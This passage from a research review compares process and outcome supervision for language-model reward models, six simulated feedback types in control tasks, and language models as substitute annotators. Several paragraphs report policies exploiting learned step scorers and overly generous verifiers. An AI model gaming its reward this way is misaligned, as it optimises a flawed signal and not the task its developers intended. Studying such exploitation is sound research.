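| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
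| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The process reward model got about nine more of the 1,319 test problems right without reinforcement learning, and about three fewer with it. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy because they come from only 200 solutions per system. For example, the 3.5 per cent could be anything from 0.5 to 6.5 per cent, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object.

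Two features of the design made a tie more likely. The process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, because 1,560 solutions were too few to train it alone, so it had learned from both kinds of label. The final answers were also selected by a weighted vote, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.4 each and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, the vote selects 12, while ordinary best-of-n sampling would select 15. Because the vote depends partly on how many solutions agree, a better reward model has less room to improve the results.

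Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome reward model had learned much of what step labels would have taught it. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a good answer.

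### A clear difference on harder problems

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder dataset, and built their reward models from GPT-4. When the process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

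Several things had changed at once:

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, large scale | Lightman and colleagues, small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH | MATH |
| Base model | 70 billion parameters | GPT-4 | About 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4 |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | 75,000 | Up to 200 per problem |
| Solutions with outcome labels | About 680,000 | About 1.2 million | The same solutions |
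| Source of step labels | People | People | The large process reward model |
| Use of the scores | Weighted vote | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |

Lightman and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of step labels. In the DeepMind study, outcome-labelled solutions outnumbered step-labelled ones by more than 400 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 in their own large experiment. Their small-scale results support this explanation, because a reward model with a little process supervision performed about as well as one with a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when both had the same number of solutions.

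The strength of the base model is a less likely cause, since the advantage also appeared in the small models. But the small experiment doesn't rule it out completely, because a GPT-4-sized reward model supplied the labels. Neither group varied the dataset while holding the rest fixed. The best evidence against difficulty as the cause is that when the MATH test problems were split into fifths by how often GPT-4 solved them, the process reward model led in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the outcome reward model got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, which means that the larger sets included wrong solutions that it scored above correct ones.

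The number of labels is therefore the most plausible explanation. A simple, direct test would have been to train a process reward model on 1,560 of the 75,000 solutions and check whether its lead disappeared. The weighted vote probably contributed little. Lightman and colleagues tried one with their process reward model and found no noticeable improvement over best-of-n, although they don't report how it changed the gap between the two reward models.

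### The same solutions, labelled two ways

The two reward models in the large-scale comparison had training data that differed in more than the kind of label. Annotators mostly labelled solutions that had wrong answers but had been rated highly by an earlier process reward model, and only about 14 per cent of the solutions they labelled were correct. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, none of which were in the annotators' set. Training it on the annotators' solutions alone would have given it very few correct examples. Lightman and colleagues tried mixing those solutions with random ones, but this didn't improve the outcome reward model.

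They therefore ran a second comparison with smaller models. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and they labelled each set of solutions in three ways:

1. The large process reward model labelled each step, up to the first one it considered wrong.
2. The large process reward model labelled the whole solution, as correct only if it accepted every step.
3. A program checked the final answer.

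The large process reward model counted a step as wrong if it gave the label "negative" a probability above 20 per cent. For example, a solution might have four steps with probabilities of 3, 8, 35 and 10 per cent, and a correct final answer. The first method labels the first two steps correct and the third wrong, then stops. The second labels the whole solution wrong, and the third labels it correct.

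Ending the step labels at the first mistake keeps their comparison with outcome labels fairly even. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label show only that nothing is wrong. If a ten-step solution is wrong and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any step, its position adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to what the outcome label shows. Lightman and colleagues also point out that without an answer key, an annotator has to find a mistake to reject a solution anyway, so step labels of this kind take little extra work.

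They trained each small reward model with three random seeds and tested it by best-of-500 sampling. Process supervision clearly outperformed both kinds of outcome supervision at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large reward model worked better than labels from automatic answer checks, presumably because the large model rejected lucky solutions like the one above.

Together the two experiments are stronger evidence than either alone. The small one has good internal validity, in König and colleagues' terms, because only the labels differ, while the large one uses the models and human annotators that the small one lacks. The same feedback design won in both, so the small-scale result for choosing among finished solutions held up at about 200 times the pretraining compute.

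### A labeller trained on steps

The labels in the small experiment came from a large reward model that was itself trained on step labels, which could bias the result. Suppose the large model wrongly rejects the eighth step of a correct ten-step solution. The process-supervised model then receives seven correct labels and one wrong one, while the outcome-supervised model receives only a wrong label. If such errors occurred independently at 2 per cent of steps, the outcome labels would be wrong for 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent of correct ten-step solutions.

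Automatic checking avoids these false alarms but accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think this weakness is greater on MATH than elsewhere, and they consider the large reward model's outcome labels the more relevant baseline. Each version of outcome supervision therefore had its own handicap, but process supervision still won on a test that counted final answers, which are exactly what automatic labels record.

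A model's step labels are probably also more consistent than people's. Annotators qualified for the work by agreeing with the researchers' own labels at least 75 per cent of the time, so their labels could still vary considerably. When a small reward model learns from a large one, its training labels lack this inconsistency, which may make process supervision look better than it would with the same number of human labels. The large-scale experiment only partly addresses this concern. Process supervision did better there with human labels, but the reward models being compared were trained on different solutions.

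The estimate for *active learning*, which means choosing the most informative examples to label, depends on the same labeller. Lightman and colleagues trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they then selected, 80 per cent were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20 per cent were the highest-scoring of the rest. From the slopes of the resulting curves, they estimate that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same results.

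The 2.6-fold gain is measured in solutions labelled, not hours of labelling. A person may need longer to find the mistake in a convincing wrong solution and is more likely to miss it, while the simulated labeller uses the same amount of computation on every solution. During the human data collection, Lightman and colleagues also retrained the reward model used to select solutions about ten times. When they tried retraining in the small experiment, it was unstable and brought no benefit. The gain is therefore evidence for choosing hard examples once, and it's unclear how much the repeated retraining added to the human dataset.

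The largest gap in this evidence is the absence of reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the generator unchanged, so their reward models only had to rank solutions that it already produced. A policy in training can learn to produce solutions that the reward model overrates. Of the two studies, only Uesato and colleagues trained policies, alternating between having the reward model pick the best of 96 samples and training the policy to imitate the picks. They found a tie between step-by-step and final-answer feedback, using step labels for 1,560 solutions.

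### Other subjects and longer solutions

Later studies have tested whether process supervision also outperforms outcome supervision outside mathematics. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 485 tasks that require a language model to call several tools in sequence, such as a search engine and a calculator. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on labels from GPT-4o and used them to pick the best of 30 attempts at each task. On attempts by an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model, the process reward model picked a correct one 42.65 per cent of the time and the outcome reward model 23.89 per cent. On attempts by a version fine-tuned for these tasks, the figure for the process reward model was 60.25 per cent, about 11 percentage points higher than for the outcome reward model.

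This looks like strong support, but it depends on how one turns many step scores into a single score. Suppose one attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, because it made a mistake and recovered, and another has 0.6 throughout. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours the steady attempt by 0.22 to 0.17. Taking the highest score favours the one that recovered. For the fine-tuned model's attempts, Nath and colleagues report the following:

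| Way of combining step scores | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Highest | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The outcome reward model scored about 49 per cent on the same attempts, so it would have won under three of the four rules for combining step scores. The choice of rule had barely mattered in mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues found a difference of less than one point between using the product and using the lowest score. Nath and colleagues also compared four kinds of step label and carried the best combination of label and rule forward, while they tested only one version of the outcome reward model. The winning rule used the highest step score, which tended to come late in the attempt, so it was close to judging the outcome. Their experiment therefore supports training on step labels more strongly than it supports judging an attempt step by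 step.

In a broader comparison, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no general advantage for process reward models. They trained outcome and process models under a common protocol. In mathematics, with human labels from Lightman and colleagues, the process model again did better. Across 14 subjects, including law and biology, the two performed about equally well. They also trained *generative* reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict. Across the 14 subjects, the generative outcome model did best overall, and the generative process model was not competitive.

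Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to the length of solutions. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good steps, independently, the probability that it accepts every step of a correct solution is 0.82 for ten steps but only 0.36 for 50. Recent language models also write long solutions in which they correct their own mistakes. A reward model that has learned to treat everything after the first error as wrong will give these solutions low scores, even if the answer is right.

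The step labels in the 14 subjects came from a language model, because expert annotators would have cost too much. Both the subject and the quality of the labels therefore changed, and either change could have removed the advantage of step-by-step feedback. When Lee and colleagues added artificial noise to the step labels in mathematics, the ordinary process reward model's performance fell more than the generative outcome model's. These results are consistent with the finding of Lightman and colleagues within mathematics, but they count against extending it to subjects where people cannot supply good step labels in large numbers.

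### Getting step judgements from outcome labels

Process supervision might be unnecessary if outcome labels contained enough information to reconstruct it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a result of this kind. They take a set of solutions with only a total reward R for each, and look for a function r that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible:

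r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²

Developers can then use r̂ wherever a method calls for step rewards. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average according to r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes a step in a given situation to how often the data contain that step in that situation. Because the bound grows only polynomially with H, Jia and colleagues argue that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not the data.

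The conversion can still require a lot of data. Keeping the bound fixed with ten times as many steps would take 1,000 times as many solutions, because n has to grow with H³. Coverage is a particular problem for language. If the situation at each step includes all the text so far, a policy that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps has a C of at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The same factor applies to process supervision, so the comparison between the two still holds, but the bound guarantees little for either. The fitted rewards also may not show where a mistake lies, since a function that puts the whole reward on the last step can match the totals perfectly. The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs in principle, so it doesn't conflict with an experiment in which one kind of reward model beat another.

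In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to judge solutions. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only for that prediction. Since checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, training also improves its checking.

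Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised the model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, from 60.3 to 85.2. An older seven-billion-parameter model, trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, scored 56.5. In a closer comparison, which used the same base model throughout, a variant that doesn't reason at length by default scored 77.7 with the method and 61.7 when trained on automatically estimated step labels. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its labels without written reasoning, the gain shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7.

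They also derive a condition for the method to work. Write D for the true outcome, Y for the true step labels, R for what the model has worked out before it starts reasoning, and Z for the reasoning. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(error rate) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information in the reasoning about which steps are correct. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty corresponding to the model's remaining errors and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, the model errs 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If knowing the step labels would instead leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and does not show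 that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

That matches their results on tool-use tasks, where an attempt can fail because of something the model never did. Average gains there were between 2.5 and 5.4 points. It also fits the warning from Uesato and colleagues that models might learn less about steps from outcomes outside mathematics. Even within mathematics, one base model's step labels got worse while it kept getting better at predicting outcomes.

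This result comes closer than any of the other later results to contradicting the earlier conclusion. Lightman and colleagues showed that a reward model that scores without reasoning first learns more from step labels than from outcome labels. If the reward model does reason first, a developer may not need to buy step labels at all. Better step labels may also be less useful than they appear. Training raised the four-billion-parameter model's score for finding mistakes by 25 points, but its accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent, on average across five mathematics benchmarks. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.1 per cent.

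### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on a very large scale, with automatic checks of the final answer as the main reward for reasoning. The team also tried process reward models but abandoned them for three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy in training will exploit a learned reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model, which takes computation and complicates training.

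DeepSeek reported that process reward models brought too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It had already worked with step rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out a training method that rewards each step separately. It also acknowledged, in line with the result of Lightman and colleagues, that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Its report answers the question that best-of-n experiments leave open, which is whether these models also help in training. But DeepSeek published no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how small the benefit was or whether better step labels would have changed it.

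*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition. Substantial gains appeared only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. A researcher who had compared outcome and step rewards on the smaller models would have seen outcome rewards fail, and might have concluded that step rewards were necessary. Size was not the only factor, since a different model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in mathematics, later reached 22.3 per cent on AIME through outcome rewards alone. Its ordinary instruction-following version scored 7.9 per cent.

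Smaller experiments since then have favoured step-level checks. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The model answered 63.7 per cent of questions correctly when rewarded for the share of steps that matched a reference solution, and 53.8 per cent when rewarded for the final answer. But the model trained on step rewards wrote longer solutions, and on a sample of 45 questions only 22 per cent of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent under outcome rewards. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues found that attention to steps improved the reasoning more than the answers. A mix of 90 per cent step reward and 10 per cent outcome reward gave 61.1 per cent correct answers and 60 per cent well-formed solutions.

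*PRIME* (2026) reports a gain with larger policies. When a 120-billion-parameter model also checked whether the reasoning was sound, average accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for a policy with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for one with 14 billion. These results conflict with DeepSeek's experience, since both concern reinforcement learning. The most likely reasons are the source of the step judgements and the size of the policy. A reference solution or a verifier many times larger than the policy is harder to exploit than a trained step scorer, and weak policies can gain more from feedback on their steps. Neither experiment shows whether the gain would persist at DeepSeek's scale.

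*VeriGate* (2026) assumes that step rewards are useful and looks for ways to add them without losing the reliability of an answer check. How badly a policy exploits step rewards may depend on the kind of mistakes the step checker makes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies with up to four billion parameters learned to apply access rules, a task where a program can determine exactly whether each reason is valid. Policies exploited checkers that were too generous, while checkers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. A checker's tendency to select the wrong outputs on a prepared set of cases predicted which of these would happen, but its overall accuracy didn't. Researchers can measure that tendency without training a policy, although the numerical relationship fitted on one set of tasks didn't hold on others.

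## Six kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks

The studies by Collins and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues each compared two or three kinds of feedback without training the generator. Simulated control tasks are small enough that researchers can train a policy every time. In such a task, a program moves a virtual body or car, and the simulator gives it a reward at each step from a known formula, such as forward speed minus effort. Researchers can hide this formula from the reward model, use it to simulate an annotator, and measure with it how well the trained policy (usually called an *agent* in this field) performs. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) did this for six kinds of feedback under one protocol.

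### Feedback as a choice

Ratings and demonstrations look too different to compare directly, so researchers need a common description of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. A function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and people tend to choose options whose behaviour has a high reward r:

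P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

In a comparison, C contains the two behaviours shown, and in a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have shown. The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice, such as switching a robot off. The person could have left it running, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do.

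The number β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If two options are worth 2 and 1 and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry and gives the better option a probability of 0.73. With β = 5, the probability is 0.99. Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that picks the most informative kind of feedback to request next. Demonstrations were best early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

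### One segment turned into six records

Suppose a simulated robot takes three steps. It strides, speeds up and stumbles, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the total (the *return*) is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 = 2.8. The method of Metz and colleagues would turn this segment into six kinds of feedback as follows, with invented numbers:

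| Kind of feedback | What the simulation does | Record for this segment |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bins | 3 out of 10, if returns run from 0 to 10 |
| Comparison | Compares the returns of two segments and drops near ties | Worse than another segment, which has a return of 4.6 |
| Demonstration | Has a trained expert start from the same position | The expert's segment, with a return of 8.9, is better than random movement |
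| Correction | Pairs the expert's segment with the original | The segment with 8.9 is better than the one with 2.8 |
| Description | Groups similar steps from all segments and averages their rewards | Steps like the second are worth 2.5 |
| Descriptive preference | Compares two of these groups | Steps like the second are better than steps like the third |

The reward model scores each step, and a segment's score is the sum of its step scores. Metz and colleagues trained the model with squared error for ratings and descriptions, and with the Bradley-Terry loss for the other four kinds of feedback. They compared demonstrations with random movement because this worked better than comparing them with other imperfect behaviour.

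### Three hundred agents

In six of the ten environments, a simulated body had to run, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and the other three were driving tasks. Metz and colleagues first trained expert agents on the true reward and kept the best four for each environment. They cut segments of up to 50 steps from 20 stages of the experts' training, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled movement. Each dataset had 10,000 segments or, for descriptions, 10,000 groups of steps.

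The reward model was a six-layer network. They repeated everything with five datasets and random seeds. Training one agent for each combination of six feedback types, ten environments and five seeds makes 300 agents. They estimate that all their experiments would take about 500 hours on a machine with four GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-hours. That is less than three of the 768-GPU-hour PPO runs behind *RewardBench 2*, although the GPUs here were older and did little of the computation.

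Descriptions and descriptive preferences were generally the best kinds of feedback, but demonstrations were best in Swimmer. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues see this as a challenge to the common assumption that comparisons are superior. In three environments, some agents did as well as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, agents did significantly worse than those trained on the true reward.

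Five runs can show only large differences between kinds of feedback. In Walker2d, which simulates a two-legged body, five expert agents trained on the true reward had final scores ranging from 3,098 to 5,860. If agents trained on learned rewards vary as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 700 points. Two kinds of feedback would then have to differ by about 1,400 points, a third of the experts' average, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. In HalfCheetah, where the experts' scores were closer together, a difference of 300 points, or 6 per cent, would be enough.

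The ranking also depended on the amount of feedback. When Metz and colleagues reduced the datasets, every kind of feedback did worse, but comparisons declined relatively little while ratings and descriptions dropped noticeably. They are cautious about this result because they formed the groups of steps from the full dataset and then deleted some of them. Forming fewer, larger groups from the start might have given a different result.

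In an earlier trial in HalfCheetah, the results also depended on the type of reward model. When an *ensemble*, which averages several networks' predictions, replaced a single network, agents trained on comparisons and descriptions did as well as agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained on ratings, demonstrations and corrections got worse. Partly because of this trial, Metz and colleagues used ensembles for all six kinds of feedback in the main experiments. Some of the lead for descriptions may therefore come from a reward model that suits them. The trial was small, with four runs per kind, and it only used feedback on single steps.

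They also combined all six reward models by averaging their scores. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in HalfCheetah but was average or worse in Walker2d.

### Noisy answers

In the main comparison, the simulated annotator never made a mistake. Metz and colleagues then added random errors drawn from a bell curve, with their size set by β. A higher β means less reliable feedback here, the opposite of its meaning in Jeon and colleagues' formula. For ratings, the standard deviation was 10β points, and they cut the curve off at 1 and 10. With β = 0.5, a segment that deserves a 10 would receive about 6.6 on average, because the error can only lower it. The noise pulls extreme ratings towards the middle as well as scattering them.

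Descriptions were the most robust to noise, which badly hurt them in only one environment, Swimmer. Agreement with the true reward fell more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise makes the reward model rely less on near ties, whose labels are most likely to flip, and more on clear differences.

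### Why agreement with the true reward is a poor guide

The reward models for Ant, a four-legged body, correlated highly with the true reward on held-out data, but the agents trained with them fell well short of the experts. In Humanoid the correlations were lower, yet agents came close to expert performance, particularly with demonstrations. Across the environments, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between this correlation and the agent's final performance. For language models, too, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor predictor of final performance.

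The Humanoid result is less strange than it looks, because different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward have this property. One of them, already known, is *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

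Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of position that is zero where the task ends. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door and receives 1 for reaching it and 0 for every other move. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be minus the distance to the door. The three moves towards the door now earn 1.2, 1.1 and 2, and the two possible moves away earn −0.7 and −0.8. The old and new rewards correlate at only 0.65 over these five moves, but walking straight to the door is best under both.

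The reverse can happen because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 1 from every step's score leaves the correlation unchanged. But if an episode ends when the body falls over, and each step now scores −0.5 instead of 0.5, the agent does best by falling at once. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine this level when both segments have the same length. Metz and colleagues did not test whether this explains the Ant result. Alternatively, the agent may have reached positions that were rare in the data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

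### What the simulation decides in advance

Descriptions do well in large part because of how the simulation produces them. With 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps and 10,000 groups, each description averages the true reward over as many as 50 similar steps. This average is almost exactly the number the reward model has to predict. A rating covers a whole segment, so the model has to infer which steps earned it, and a comparison provides only one bit of information.

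A person could hardly provide such descriptions. A step in HalfCheetah consists of 17 numbers for the body's posture and speed and six for the forces at its joints, and the annotator would have to say how much reward that combination deserves. People can judge features they recognise. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), for example, 24 of the 36 participants stated which mushrooms they preferred and also which features of the mushrooms they preferred. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect from people. The descriptions they used are, in König and colleagues' terms, a proxy treatment.

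The demonstrations are similarly unrealistic, since they come from agents trained on the true reward for between 100,000 and two million steps, depending on the environment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, a tool for collecting several kinds of feedback, warn that people may be unable to demonstrate continuous control at all. Even steering a circle around a screen was awkward in the user study for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), where the interface ran at six steps per second and the circle kept sliding in its last direction if a participant was too slow. But the simulation makes little use of its demonstrations. Its reward model learns only that a demonstration is better than random movement, whereas Jeon and colleagues' formula treats a demonstration as better than every alternative.

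The simulated errors are also simpler than human ones. For demonstrations, Metz and colleagues added noise to the recorded positions and actions without running the simulation again, so a wrong action doesn't lead to a worse position, as it would for a person. For comparisons, the noise mostly flips close comparisons and leaves out misclicks and misunderstandings. Metz and colleagues note that it may understate human error. For ratings, Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected from it. A person might then give the same walk a 7 early in training and a 4 later. The simulation's bins stay fixed, and adding noise doesn't reproduce this shift.

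Finally, the experiment gives each kind of feedback the same number of items, though some kinds take longer to give. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people watching three of the simulated bodies used in this experiment gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. At those speeds, 10,000 ratings take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19, so giving each kind equal time would favour ratings more than the experiment does.

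Speed alone doesn't determine which kind of feedback is better, however. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), labels on single items were quicker to give than comparisons, but after 20 minutes of feedback the methods that used comparisons were considerably ahead. Some kinds of feedback also take more effort than others. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who guided a robot by hand reported an average physical demand of 31.7, compared with 3.8 for a separate group who answered comparison questions.

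### A proof in favour of comparisons

In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that comparisons narrow down the true reward more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · Φ. Each piece of feedback then rules out some of the possible weights:

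w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

Suppose a robot can take three paths from the same starting point, and the features are progress and effort. Path A scores (4, 2), path B (2, 1) and path C (1, 2). The true weights are 1 for progress and −1 for effort, so the paths are worth 2, 1 and −1. A demonstration of A shows that A is at least as good as B and C. The weights (1, 3), which wrongly reward effort, satisfy both conditions because they give the paths scores of 10, 5 and 7. A comparison showing that B is better than C rules these weights out.

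The proof generalises this example. A demonstration, correction or stop reveals only the results of comparisons, so a complete set of comparisons must narrow the weights at least as much. Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison adds something new, in which case the complete set narrows the weights strictly more. They also assume that the annotator makes no mistakes and that every pair of paths is available for comparison.

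Metz and colleagues' results are compatible with this theorem, partly because 10,000 comparisons would cover only 0.02 per cent of the almost 50 million possible pairs of 10,000 segments. A set of comparisons also provides the same information as a demonstration only if someone has already produced the best path and put it in a pair. Larian and colleagues themselves found that limiting the amount of feedback was enough to reverse the ranking. In a small grid world with between 1 and 20 queries, demonstrations always left the fewest weights still possible, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. Comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 queries.

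Assuming a weighted sum also makes comparisons more informative than they would be for a neural network, which can represent many more rewards. Skalse and colleagues did not make this assumption, and they showed that even error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0. Error-free comparisons show only their order, which would be the same if they were worth 3, 1 and 0. An agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two, worth 1.5 on average, should take the middle outcome under the first set of values and the gamble under the second. Errors of the Bradley-Terry kind would help here, because people make more mistakes on close pairs, and the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the values are.

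The theorem leaves out ratings and descriptions, so it doesn't cover the kinds of feedback that did best in the simulation. Under its assumptions, exact descriptions would beat comparisons. With two features, descriptions giving the true values of two different steps provide two equations in two unknowns, which determine the weights. No number of comparisons can determine the weights, because doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged.

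The theorem also addresses a different question from the experiment. The weights (1, 3) are wrong, but an agent that uses them still chooses path A. The error matters only if A is unavailable, because the agent would then take C instead of B. Metz and colleagues tested each agent in the environment its feedback came from, where such errors can remain harmless.

### From simulated bodies to language models

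For the ranking to hold for language models, annotators would need to give descriptions of text that are about as accurate as the simulated ones. In text, each step adds one token to everything written so far, and 50 half-finished sentences can't be averaged the way 50 similar postures can be averaged into roughly another posture. The closest realistic equivalent is probably a scored rule, such as "an answer that opens with flattery loses two points". The simulation did not test whether people can score such rules consistently.

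The reward model would also need examples of most of what the policy might do during training. The control data covered every stage from beginner to expert, but a language model can write answers unlike any that annotators have seen. New prompts are also a problem, because the feedback may not have determined the reward for them. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in ways that matter in another.

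Demonstrations would have to come from writers who outperform the policy by as much as the expert agents did, and such writers become harder to find as language models improve. Errors and annotation times would have to differ between the kinds of feedback roughly as the simulation assumes. There would also have to be a true reward for the feedback to reflect. In their earlier survey, Metz and colleagues point out that none may exist for outputs that people judge by subjective and inconsistent preferences.

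Metz and colleagues don't claim that their ranking applies to language models. They list language models and feedback from real people as future work, and recommend basing simulated errors on measurements of human annotators. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, improved how feedback is combined. It learns one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, and treats ratings as ordered categories with learned spacing, not as exact numbers. The combination performed better than the single kinds of feedback, but the tests again used simulated feedback in control tasks.

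## Language models standing in for human annotators

Metz and colleagues could compute their feedback from a known reward formula. Nobody has such a formula for text, so a gold reward model or a prompted language model has to replace the human annotator, as PaLI did for attribute scores in the study by Collins and colleagues. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from prompted language models, then repeated much of the experiment with paid annotators. This is the fullest check of a substitute annotator so far, but it covers only one kind of feedback.

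### Thirteen annotators and a coin

The simulator makes pairwise choices using 13 annotators, each of which is a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use the older Davinci003. The prompts differ in format and in the examples they contain, and two of the GPT-4 prompts include an instruction to favour long or short answers. The simulator shuffles the order of the two answers because the models tend to choose whichever comes first.

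It then flips 25 per cent of the choices at random, to imitate a person who would answer differently on another day. If a share p of the unflipped choices favours answer A, the share after flipping is

p′ = 0.25 + 0.5p

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random turns a unanimous choice into a 75-to-25 split and leaves an even split even. This adds noise without changing which answer the annotators prefer on average. Labeling half the pairs at random has the same effect, so the models only have to label the other half. This lowers the cost from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

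Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 per cent of the time, and a further crowdworker agreed with that majority 66 per cent of the time. People preferred the longer answer in 62 per cent of pairs, and the simulator did in 64 per cent.

### The same methods with human feedback

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions, and both the simulator and a group of 16 crowdworkers labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels with several learning methods and counted how often each model's answers to 805 test instructions beat Davinci003's. The simulator, without label flips, judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels.

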